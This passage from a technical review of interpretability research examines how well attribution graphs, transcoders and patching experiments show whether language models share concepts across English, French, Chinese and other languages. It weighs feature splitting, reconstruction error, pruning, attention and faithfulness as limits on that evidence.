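Researchers who compare vocabularies have a similar problem. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026), a paper on training multilingual models with alternatives to ordinary spelling, measures how many tokens two languages share. It warns that a plain IoU counts rare tokens as much as common ones, that punctuation inflates the overlap, and that corpora of unequal size bias the result. Its remedies include weighting tokens by how often each language uses them and drawing samples of equal size. Both would also work for features. But no weighting can include what the features fail to reconstruct, and this limits what an analysis of features can establish, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes for sparse autoencoders.

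### Feature splitting and retrained dictionaries

Lindsey and colleagues call the degree of generalisation they measure "only a lower bound" because of feature splitting. Two distinct features may contribute to the same mechanism, and a count will then leave out the connection between them.

Suppose the model represents smallness the same way in English and French. A small dictionary might have one feature for it, active in both languages, so the IoU for that concept would be 1. A larger dictionary for the same model might have three features, one for smallness in general, one for the word "small" and one for "petit". The English text would activate the first two and the French text the first and third, so the IoU would be 0.33. A still larger dictionary might drop the general feature, making the IoU zero.

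General features can also be inactive on particular words they should cover. In a known failure of sparse autoencoders, a feature for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because a specific feature for "lion" is active instead. Similarly, a feature for smallness might be active on most French words for small things but not on "petit".

A similar effect may explain part of what Karne found in Serbian. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described the content, so all of them would count as shared between those two languages. At a late layer, they were inactive in 30% of cases on the Serbian version of the same sentence, compared with 7% for an English paraphrase and 15% for the original Russian sentence. The selection favours English and Russian, so the size of the gap is partly an artefact. But the selection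 can't explain why the features were inactive in 35% of cases when the Serbian sentences were in Cyrillic and only 26% when the same sentences were in Latin script. Karne suggests that this may reflect how little Serbian Cyrillic there is in the training data, but acknowledges that a more general, related feature might be active in place of the missing one. In that case, the concept would be present even though counting shared features would not detect it.

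Splitting is a good reason to think that counts underestimate sharing, but other errors inflate the counts, so they can't generally be called a lower bound. Long texts raise IoU, and so do features that respond to several unrelated things. Whether a given count is too low or too high depends on which errors are larger, and a baseline measured on unrelated texts corrects for only some of them.

Training doesn't always produce the same dictionary, at least for sparse autoencoders, and this might make splitting harder to manage. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then looked for the best one-to-one matching between each pair's two sets of features.

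Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two autoencoders twice, once by encoder vector (what activates the feature) and once by decoder vector (what it adds to the reconstruction). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. For Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of about 32,000 features met this criterion. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 features did. The shared fraction was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. Some older types of autoencoder were considerably more stable.

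Some features with no close counterpart in the other autoencoder were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model actually uses.

This affects some counts more than others. The 27 antonym features come from one cross-layer transcoder. If transcoders vary as much as autoencoders do, a second one might give a different set of features, and the number active on all three prompts might not be 20. An average over hundreds of sentences could be much more stable, because two dictionaries may divide up the same activity differently and still give a similar rate of overlap. Encouragingly, Karne's comparisons held up under changes to the dictionary's size and sparsity, and their qualitative structure also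 appeared in Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of autoencoders.

The direct test would be to train several transcoders on one model, changing only the random seed, and repeat each count. This would take a lot of compute. Harrasse and colleagues report that their models and transcoders took thousands of GPU-hours to train, and acknowledge that they have not fully examined how sensitive the training is to the seed.

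## Experiments that swap features between languages

Researchers can test whether a feature found in an English sentence would do the same job in a French one by activating it while the model processes the French sentence and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Counting shared features can't establish this. Lindsey and colleagues ran three such experiments on the antonym prompts, one each for the operation (find the antonym), the operand ("small") and the language.

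### Three swaps on the antonym prompts

To change the operation, they first traced another English prompt:

> A synonym of "small" is "

The researchers found a cluster of synonym features at the last token position, in the same middle layers as the antonym features. On the three antonym prompts, they then pushed the antonym features to negative values and activated the synonym features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered with a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt, although each prompt still called for an antonym.

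The swap worked only when the synonym features were much more active than they naturally are. Lindsey and colleagues set them to six times their activation in the prompt they came from. The swap began to work at about four times that activation, and this crossover point was fairly consistent across English, French and Chinese.

To change the operand, the researchers used the English antonym prompt with "hot" in place of "small". Early features on the token "hot" represent heat, and early features on "small" represent size. The researchers replaced the size features on "small", "petit" and 小 with the heat features, and the model answered with an antonym of "hot" in the language of each prompt. They had chosen both groups of features for their influence in the graphs, so the result also suggests that influence is a useful guide to which features matter.

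Replacing the language features in the first few layers at the last position with those of another language changed the language of the answer, but the model still gave the opposite of "small". Harrasse and colleagues instead changed the output language of their models by intervening on a few language features in the final layers.

### How constrained patching works

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers, which makes it awkward to change. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 3's output may depend partly on layer 2's. If researchers add the feature's contribution at both layers while the model runs, layer 3 may receive it twice, once directly and once through layer 2.

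Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose an intervention layer $k$ and calculate in advance what every MLP output up to that layer should be after the change. If $S$ is the group of features to change, and each feature $i$ in it goes from activation $a_i$ to $a'_i$, the new outputs are

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + \sum_{i \in S} (a'_i - a_i)\, W_{dec,i}^{\ell_i \to \ell} \qquad \text{for } \ell \le k$$

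Here $y^{\ell}$ is the MLP output from the unaltered run, and $\ell_i$ is the layer at which feature $i$ reads the residual stream. The experiment holds the MLP outputs at these values up to layer $k$, and after that the model computes its own response.

Some of the effects therefore agree with the graph by construction. Ameisen and colleagues say that these direct effects come "for free". Suppose a feature has activation 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a target at or before the intervention layer. It contributes 2 to the target's input. If researchers set the activation to −4, the feature contributes −2, and the target's input falls by 4. The graph predicts the same change because the experiment and the graph use the same linear weights and frozen attention patterns.

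The graph's predictions can be wrong for layers after the intervention. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or a chain of several steps in the graph may not exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

In the synonym swap, the "say large" features weakened while features upstream of the antonym group stayed the same. The unchanged upstream features are not evidence for the graph, because the model computes earlier layers before it reaches the altered ones. The weakening of "say large" tests the graph only if those features come after the intervention layer. The model's answer, a synonym in the right language, is the result that could most easily have turned out differently.

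The antonym features seem to work through attention, which complicates this swap. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments. If Lindsey and colleagues did the same here, the synonym features produced the right answer without the route that the antonym features normally use. If they let the patterns change, the swap may have used that route, but the right answer alone wouldn't show that it did.

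An alternative method, iterative patching, recalculates the features at each layer as the change spreads. It captures indirect effects that constrained patching suppresses, but its errors can build up from layer to layer. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that offers both methods and works on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers could use it to run similar swaps on open models, with different donor prompts and strengths.

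### What the swaps support

The three swaps are good evidence for the claim of exchange, the third of the five claims about a shared concept. They show that features from an English prompt can lead the model to the right answer in French and Chinese. Disrupting the model at random would be unlikely to produce antonyms of "hot" in three languages.

The swap experiments are weaker evidence of what the model does when nobody intervenes. If the effect of the synonym features were proportional to their activation, then at their normal activation they would close only about a quarter of the gap between the two answers, and something else would have to close the rest.

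The synonym features may have needed a multiplier of six partly because the researchers found only some of the features involved. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture mechanisms incompletely, even when the features play the expected roles. In one of their acronym graphs, reversing the sign of a group with a single feature barely changed the answer, but setting it to −5 times its normal value did. Another group in the same graph had six features. If the synonym group is also incomplete, we don't know how much of the normal computation it accounts for.

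The consistent crossover at about four times is more informative than the success at six. If the synonym features had much weaker connections to the answer in French than in English, we would expect the French prompt to need a higher multiple. The consistency is therefore modest evidence that the connections are similar across languages, and it gives some support to a shared mechanism. However, the crossover also depends on how strongly the model favoured the original answer in each language, so a weaker preference for that answer could offset a weaker connection.

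The swaps also don't rule out other routes to the answer. The French prompt might use French-specific antonym features alongside the shared ones, and a signal at six times its normal strength could overpower both. Setting the shared features to zero and checking whether the model still answers "grand" would better test whether it relies on them. Ameisen and colleagues report that in their inhibition experiments, setting features to zero often doesn't change the answer meaningfully, and they have to use negative multiples of the features' normal strength. We would expect this if other features, or parts of the computation that the transcoder misses, can often sustain the answer without the inhibited features.

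### Reverse swaps, controls and dose-response curves

The synonym and heat features both came from English prompts, and English may be a special case. Lindsey and colleagues found that the multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on English answers than on answers in other languages, and they describe English as the default output. A reverse swap would take synonym features from a French prompt and activate them in the English and Chinese prompts. If they also worked at about four times their normal strength, the choice of English as the source would matter much less. If they worked only in French, the swap would work from English to French but not from French to English.

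*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) includes a two-way swap of the output language. The prompts give examples such as "water → eau" without naming a language, so the model must infer which one to translate into. The experimenters swapped a small, learned set of directions in the model's state between prompts for two output languages. Accuracy was 66.7% one way and 65.3% the other. When they instead replaced everything outside those directions, accuracy was 0% both ways. This control makes it much harder to attribute the result to general disruption.

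For the antonym prompts, a comparable control would activate unrelated features at six times their normal strength. A second control would suppress the antonym features and add nothing. This second control matters most for the synonym swap, because the "predict size" group in the French graph could make "petit" more likely. Suppressing the antonym features might then be enough to make the model output a word for "small", even without the synonym features.

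Lindsey and colleagues' comparison of the two groups' vectors counts against this explanation. Every synonym encoder vector had a positive inner product with every antonym encoder vector, so they point in broadly similar directions. The decoder vectors were at most slightly opposed. Suppressing "antonym" is therefore not the same as activating "synonym", although it could still lead to the same answer on this prompt.

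A dose-response curve would plot the probability of each answer against the strength of the injected features. The crossover at about four times normal strength is one point on that curve. The rest of the curve would show whether the features have a small effect at normal strength or no effect until they pass some threshold. Two languages could have the same crossover but different curves, for example if the French answer changed gradually and the Chinese one suddenly. Injecting unrelated features at the same strengths would show how much of the effect comes from strength alone.

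### Swapping whole states instead of features

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested the exchange of concepts without a transcoder. They used activation patching, which copies the model's entire state at one token position from one prompt to another. Nobody has to label or group features, and the method needs no multiplier because the model itself produced the copied values.

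Their prompts give five translated words as examples and then ask for a sixth:

> English: "cloud" - Français: "

In the main experiment, they ran the open model Llama 2 7B on two prompts at once. For example, the source prompt might ask for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the state at the last position of the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time, and looked at the next-token probabilities. The averages over 200 pairs of prompts, built from 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts, showed three stages:

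| Layers at which they copied the state | Most likely answer in the example |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| After about 16 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copy changed the language but not the concept. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the model determines the output language at this position first and brings in the concept a few layers later. They checked the early range with source prompts made of random words in random languages, which pose an impossible task. Copying from these prompts in layers 0 to 11 did not impair the translation, so the last position probably holds nothing specific to the translation in those layers.

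To change the concept and keep the language, they copied the state at the end of the word to be translated, at a chosen starting layer and every later one. When the starting layer was anywhere from 0 to 15, the model gave the source concept in the target language, in this case the Chinese word for "book".

This result alone doesn't require a shared concept. The model might have a German-specific representation of "book" and a separate translation circuit for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several source prompts in different languages. Suppose the state for a word is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a part $z_{\ell_i}$ for its language. The average over $k$ prompts is then

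$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( z_C + z_{\ell_i} \right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging across languages leaves the concept intact and mixes only the language part. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would blend German "book", Dutch "book" and so on, and that blend should work poorly in a circuit for one pair of languages.

The average worked better than the state from a single prompt, raising the probability of the source concept in Chinese. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples did not raise it, so the gain seems to come from mixing languages and not just from smoothing out noise.

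The choice of languages could account for part of the gain, though. The source words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the target language was Chinese, so one of the averaged states came from the Chinese word that the model was supposed to produce. Dumas and colleagues did replicate the averaging experiment with other languages.

They also found the same improvement in five more models: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. But in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, the middle range in which only the language changes was less pronounced, which suggests that these models compute the language and the concept closer to the same time.

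Dumas and colleagues also put the averaged state into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition. The resulting definitions were about as close to the reference definitions as, or closer than, those the model wrote when given the word itself. This makes it less likely that the averaged state is useful only for translation.

These experiments support the results of the operand and language swaps by Lindsey and colleagues, using different models, a different task and many more prompts. They don't test the operation swap, because translating a word doesn't require turning one concept into another, as finding its antonym does. They also can't show which part of the copied state matters or how later layers use it. The concepts came from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture, such as an ant or a book. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently,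 as might words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", a feeling of solitude in the woods that has no simple equivalent in many languages.

### Later patching experiments

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging experiment with a stricter choice of languages. Their main condition left out English and both languages of the target prompt, so the average couldn't contain the answer. They used 256 pairs of nouns, drawn from 398 concepts with human translations. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right, because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may begin with the same token.

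They applied this to 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. For most pairs of languages, translation from the averaged state was at least as accurate as ordinary translation of the same word, even early in training. The result's strength varied by language, and languages with a larger share of the training data were better aligned with the shared representation. This is stronger evidence for exchange than the original averaging experiment, although it comes from a small model.

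Körner and colleagues also read the answers by hand, which showed that some of the apparent gains from averaging are changes in behaviour and not better translation. EuroLLM often copies a French word that is also an English word. Asked to translate "coin", which means "corner", it answers "coin". An average over other languages doesn't carry the French spelling, so the model has nothing to copy and translates the concept instead. Averaging can also settle the sense of an ambiguous word. The French "femme" can mean "woman" or "wife", and the model chooses "woman" when the dataset expects "wife". Many other languages have separate words for the two, so an average over them can supply the intended sense. The patch still transfers a concept between languages in these cases, but a higher score doesn't measure how language-neutral the concept is.

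*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) applies patching to models trained separately, each on a single language. The experimenters take the English model's state for a country's name and put it into a model for French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese, to test whether that country's capital becomes more likely. They first rotate the state to fit the receiving model, because the two models have no common coordinates.

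The design includes several controls that would also improve the antonym swaps. A patch from the receiving model's own run sets a ceiling, a patch without the rotation tests whether the rotation matters, and a random vector with the same mean and variability as real states tests for disruption. The random vector is essential because a patch counts as successful if it raises the probability of the donor's capital by any amount, which a meaningless patch could do about half the time. The experiment uses 870 pairs of facts for each receiving language.

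If the rotated states outperform these controls, states can be exchanged between two models that share no features or weights. A successful swap between languages would then be evidence that a model represents the concept in compatible ways in both languages, but it could do so with a separate mechanism for each.

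## What the replacement model leaves unexplained

Researchers would have to compare the connections inside the model to tell one shared mechanism from two compatible ones, and an attribution graph contains only some of those connections. The features don't capture everything the MLP blocks compute, pruning removes more, and the method takes the attention patterns as given. Any of these gaps could be larger in one language than in another.

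### Reconstruction error

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for their largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, with 235 features active on an average token. For the 18-layer research model, the error is about 11.5% with 88 active features. Normalised error usually means the squared error divided by the variance of the outputs. On that definition, the typical error vector for the Haiku transcoder would be almost half as long as the typical departure of an MLP output from its average, because the square root of 0.217 is about 0.47.

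These errors compound when the transcoder replaces every MLP block at once, because each layer receives input already altered by earlier errors, so the 18-layer replacement model matched the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This removes easy cases, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. But the translated antonym prompts were run on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder has nearly twice the error of the 18-layer model's.

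The local replacement model adds back whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so its correct answers in French and Chinese are not evidence that the features explain the original model's computation equally well in both languages.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores that weight errors by their influence, because an error's size doesn't show whether it affected the answer.

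The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. Let $e_t$ be the fraction of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes, and $I_t$ the node's influence on the output. Over all nodes with incoming edges, the score is

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

The replacement score follows every path back to where it starts, which is either an input token or an error node. It is the fraction of the influence that starts at input tokens:

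$$R = \frac{I_{tokens}}{I_{tokens} + I_{errors}}$$

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one layer of features, those features get 80% of theirs from an earlier layer, and the earlier layer gets 80% from the input tokens. Errors supply the other 20% at each step. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or 0.51, because an error can enter at any of the three steps.

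In one example graph for the 18-layer model, where the prompt is "Examiner interviews are available via" and the answer is "telephone", the completeness score is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.61. With per-layer transcoders instead of the cross-layer one, the scores on the same prompt are 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is probably lower because the paths are longer. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. These numbers all describe single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 short passages and found that they improve with the number of features, with diminishing returns.

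*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on the open models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-2's graph for 'The opposite of "large" is', which is close to the antonym prompts, has a replacement score of 0.77, so error nodes are the source of 23% of the influence even on a short English sentence. Lindsey and colleagues give no such scores for the English, French and Chinese graphs in their case study, so a reader can't tell whether the three graphs are equally complete.

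A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 transcoder to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the unexplained variance barely changed, but the graph's replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A comparison of languages should therefore report the graph scores as well as the reconstruction error.

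### Bounds on the shared part

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that features carry 70% of the influence on a French answer and error nodes carry the other 30%. Three quarters of the features' influence comes from features that also influence the English answer. The shared part of the whole computation is then at least

$$0.70 \times 0.75 = 52.5\%$$

It is exactly this if nothing in the error nodes is shared. If everything in them is shared, the figure is 52.5% plus 30%, or 82.5%. In general, if features carry a fraction $f$ of the influence and a fraction $s$ of that is shared, the shared part $S$ of the whole satisfies

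$$fs \le S \le fs + (1 - f)$$

The width of this range is simply the influence of the error nodes. Counting the features more carefully doesn't narrow it.

The range matters most when researchers compare pairs of languages. Suppose the Chinese graph also has 70% of its influence in features, but only 60% of that is shared with English. The shared part then lies between 42% and 72%, which overlaps with the French range. So a measured gap of 15 percentage points wouldn't establish that English shares more with French than with Chinese. With this much error, the gap would have to exceed 43 points for the ranges not to overlap.

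These are worst cases, and the truth is probably between them. If the missing part were shared to the same degree as the rest, the French figure would be 75%. I suspect it's lower, because the missing part probably contains more than its share of language-specific computation. A concept that occurs in every language appears more often in the transcoder's training data than one that occurs only in French, so the transcoder is more likely to learn a feature for it.

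It's also hard to say what "shared" means for an error node. The node has no incoming edges in the graph, but the output it represents has causes in the original model. Those causes may include shared features, so some of the 30% could be a further effect of those features that the graph doesn't show.

### What pruning removes

Pruning makes the unexplained part larger, because a removed feature counts as an error when researchers score the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with one acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA":

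| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A reader would have to examine more than four times as many nodes to raise completeness from 0.70 to 0.87. Much of what pruning removes is therefore spread thinly over many features.

The threshold applies to cumulative influence, so pruning keeps roughly the same share of node influence in every language, but not necessarily the same proportion of shared features. If a French answer depends on a few strong shared features and many weak French ones, pruning will remove mostly the French ones, and the graph will look more multilingual than the computation is. The graph can also look less multilingual than the computation if the shared features are weak and a few language-specific ones are strong.

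The simplified diagrams leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams often omit "boring" but necessary features, such as those for "this is a math problem". Lindsey and colleagues say that a large fraction of the active features and edges on a given prompt are boring. Omitting them is sensible in a diagram about arithmetic, but in a comparison of languages, a feature for "this text is in French" may look just as boring even though it is part of what the comparison is supposed to measure.

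### Why attention heads look where they do

Lindsey and colleagues describe the attention step between "antonym" and "large" in the French graph as a kind of counterexample to their method. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) returned to the same French prompt in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, using a method that covers attention.

An attention head gives a score to each pair of positions. The query position receives information, and the key position supplies it. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the model's states at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head, the score is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, up to a scale factor. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each state as a sum of features. Let the query-side features have activations $a_i$ and vectors $u_i$, and the key-side features activations $b_j$ and vectors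 $v_j$. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

A large term means that a particular query feature and a particular key feature together raise the head's score.

A second calculation measures how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph. For a source feature $s$ in one layer and a target feature $t$ in the next, the contribution of head $h$ is

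$$a_s\, a_t \left( v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s \right) \cdot \mathrm{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

Here $O_h V_h$ is the matrix that transforms the information the head moves, and the last factor is how much the head attends from the target's position to the source's position.

Tracing an edge through the attention heads that carry it is impractical with cross-layer transcoders, because two features may be many layers apart and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore put a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one layer of attention. But edges through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, which makes them harder to interpret and more specific to the prompt.

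On the French prompt, a small set of attention heads carries the edges from "small" to "large". Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side of these heads. The model became much less likely to answer "large" in French and instead predicted "petit" itself or synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. They think the model mixes at least two mechanisms here.

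This is good evidence that the "opposite" features help direct these heads. The reversal of meaning may then happen in the heads. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes heads, in models of various sizes and architectures, whose matrices map a word to its opposite, such as "hot" to "cold" or "north" to "south". If Claude 3.5 Haiku has heads of this kind, the central step of the antonym prompt happens in a component that the cross-layer transcoder doesn't break down into features.

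The antonym case study fills in the missing step only for the French prompt. Comparing languages would require the same two calculations for the English and Chinese prompts. If the same heads carry the step in all three, and the same pairs of features raise the heads' scores, that would be strong evidence for a shared mechanism on this question. The heads could also differ while the features at each end stay the same, and the earlier graphs are compatible with either result.

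Even then, similar scores could produce different attention. A head divides its attention between positions in proportion to the exponentials of their scores, so the adjective's share also depends on the scores of the other words. If a head gives the adjective a score of 3 and five other positions a score of 0, it puts 80% of its attention on the adjective. If one of those five also scores 3, the adjective gets only 45%. A French sentence and its English translation could differ in this way even if their adjectives have identical scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which of the other positions matter.

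Their interventions also suggest that heads can replace each other. In a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", they had to change between 3% and 10% of heads to stop the model from repeating the name. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They attribute this to later heads starting to attend when earlier ones stop. So if the model still produced the French antonym without a few heads, those heads might still be responsible for it under normal conditions.

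Others have since extended the study of attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the joint space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with attention nodes for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, using replacement models from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Researchers outside the large companies could use it to trace translated prompts. But attention tracing isn't yet standard, and CLT-Forge, for example, still freezes attention patterns.

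### Features that stay inactive

An attribution graph normally contains only active features, but a feature may also matter because something has switched it off. This probably happens in the antonym prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for an English opening quotation mark have a weak and mixed direct effect on the English "say large" features. The quotation-mark features seem to work mainly by suppressing features that suppress "large" in English and promote it in other languages.

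If some features are completely suppressed on the English prompt, they don't appear in the English graph, even though suppressing them helps produce the answer "big". The same features might be active and visible in the French graph. A reader comparing the two graphs would then see these features only in French and might miss their role in the English answer.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts and examining every feature that is active on at least one of them. Translations are natural pairs to compare. Examining every feature would be laborious for long texts, but feasible for three prompts about the word "small".

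### Mechanistic faithfulness

Besides leaving out parts of the computation, a graph can describe a computation that the original model doesn't perform. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the match between the replacement model's mechanisms and those of the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms give the same result. A transcoder learns to reproduce outputs, so it may compute them differently from the original model.

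Cross-layer transcoders seem particularly prone to leaving out intermediate steps. Suppose that in the original model, feature A activates B in the next layer, and B activates C in the one after. A cross-layer feature can write to every later layer, so a single feature for A could write the effects of B and C directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model that computes Boolean functions, where the true circuit is known. The transcoders turned circuits with several steps into sums of one-step circuits, and their explanations still matched the model's behaviour.

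Something similar may happen in real language models. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model give a seven-step path through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses all seven steps into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model has such a chain, the shorter graph is unfaithful.

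A model can process translated prompts by different routes that look the same in the attribution graphs. It might go from "small" directly to "big" in English, but in French go from "petit" to a general concept of largeness and then to "grand". If the transcoder flattens the French route into one step, the graphs match even though the mechanisms differ. Flattening could also remove an intermediate step that both languages share, so it doesn't always exaggerate the similarity.

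Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness in two ways. First, they switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graphs predict fairly well which features will have larger effects. But the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. Constrained patching also nearly guarantees some of the direct effects, so 0.72 somewhat overstates how well the graphs predict.

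The second test compares the local replacement model with the original as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to both models and measured how the change spread. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. Even with perfectly matched sizes, it implies a normalised error of at least

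$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

So nearly all of the error at this point comes from the direction of the response, not its size.

The agreement gets much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the response. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators are partly responsible, since the original model rescales its state at each layer and the local replacement model can't adjust. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but they were slightly less faithful in direction and clearly less faithful in size.

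This decay is a problem especially for the antonym graphs, because their size features are in early layers and their output features are in late ones. A claim about the whole route from "petit" to "grand" therefore depends on effects over many layers, where the replacement model matches the original least closely. The swap experiments partly make up for this because they measure the final answer in the original model, but they don't confirm each edge along the route.

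### Error that differs between languages

All of these scores could be worse in some languages than in others. Training minimises the average error over the transcoder's training data, so a language that makes up a small part of the data has little effect on the result. If a fraction $p_l$ of the data is in language $l$, where the error is $E_l$, the average is

$$E = \sum_l p_l E_l$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of the data is English with an error of 18%, and 10% is Chinese with an error of 55%. The average is 21.7%, the published figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The real Chinese error may be far from 55%, but we can't rule out an error that high from the average alone.

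Ameisen and colleagues trained the Haiku transcoder on about 16 billion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuning data, but they don't state the mixture of languages. Draye and colleagues trained their open transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages almost entirely in English. A French prompt is therefore unusual input for these transcoders, even if Llama handles French well.

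Ameisen and colleagues failed to fully trace a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the origin of the features that led the model to refuse. Ordinary French is far less unusual, but a language with very little training data might be closer to the scrambled text. The missing features that Karne found in Serbian, especially in Cyrillic, would fit that pattern.

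A higher error in one language can bias the measured sharing in either direction. The transcoder might fail to activate shared features on Serbian text, which would make Serbian appear to share less than it does. Or it might have learned the shared features from English but not the features specific to Serbian, which would make Serbian appear to share more. Suppose 60% of the true influence is shared and 40% is specific to Serbian. If features capture 90% of the shared part but only half of the specific part, shared features carry 54% of the total influence and Serbian-specific features carry 20%. Sharing would then appear to be 54/74, or 73%, when the true figure is 60%.

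Neither Ameisen and colleagues nor Draye and colleagues break down their error or graph scores by language. The problem should be smaller for transcoders trained on models without a dominant language, such as some that Harrasse and colleagues studied, if the transcoder's training data is also balanced. For other models, a breakdown would take fairly little work. Anyone with access to the transcoder could run it on the translated paragraphs used for the overlap measurements and average the error separately for each language.

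Comparing graph scores would take more work, but Ameisen and colleagues have already published graphs for the 18-layer model on "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and on a French counterpart, "Fait: Michael Jordan joue au". Comparing the two graphs' completeness and replacement scores would be a first check on whether the French graph leaves more of the computation unexplained. However, the prompts aren't exact translations, and one pair can't establish a general difference.

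## What three translations of one prompt can show about other prompts

The claim that a model shares concepts between languages applies to a huge number of prompts, and researchers have traced almost none of them. How far evidence from one prompt extends to others depends on how researchers chose the prompt, how many independent cases they have, and how much the model's internal steps vary between prompts.

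### How Anthropic chose its cases

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published case studies come from that quarter, and they call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample".

Because of this bias, the published cases will make sharing look more common than it is if sharing is rarer on prompts that are hard to trace. Some graphs fail because error nodes dominate them, which probably happens more often with rare words and with languages that were scarce in the transcoder's training data. Others fail because the important step happens in attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph shows that the model picks "B" because a feature marks that option as correct, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945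 as the right year.

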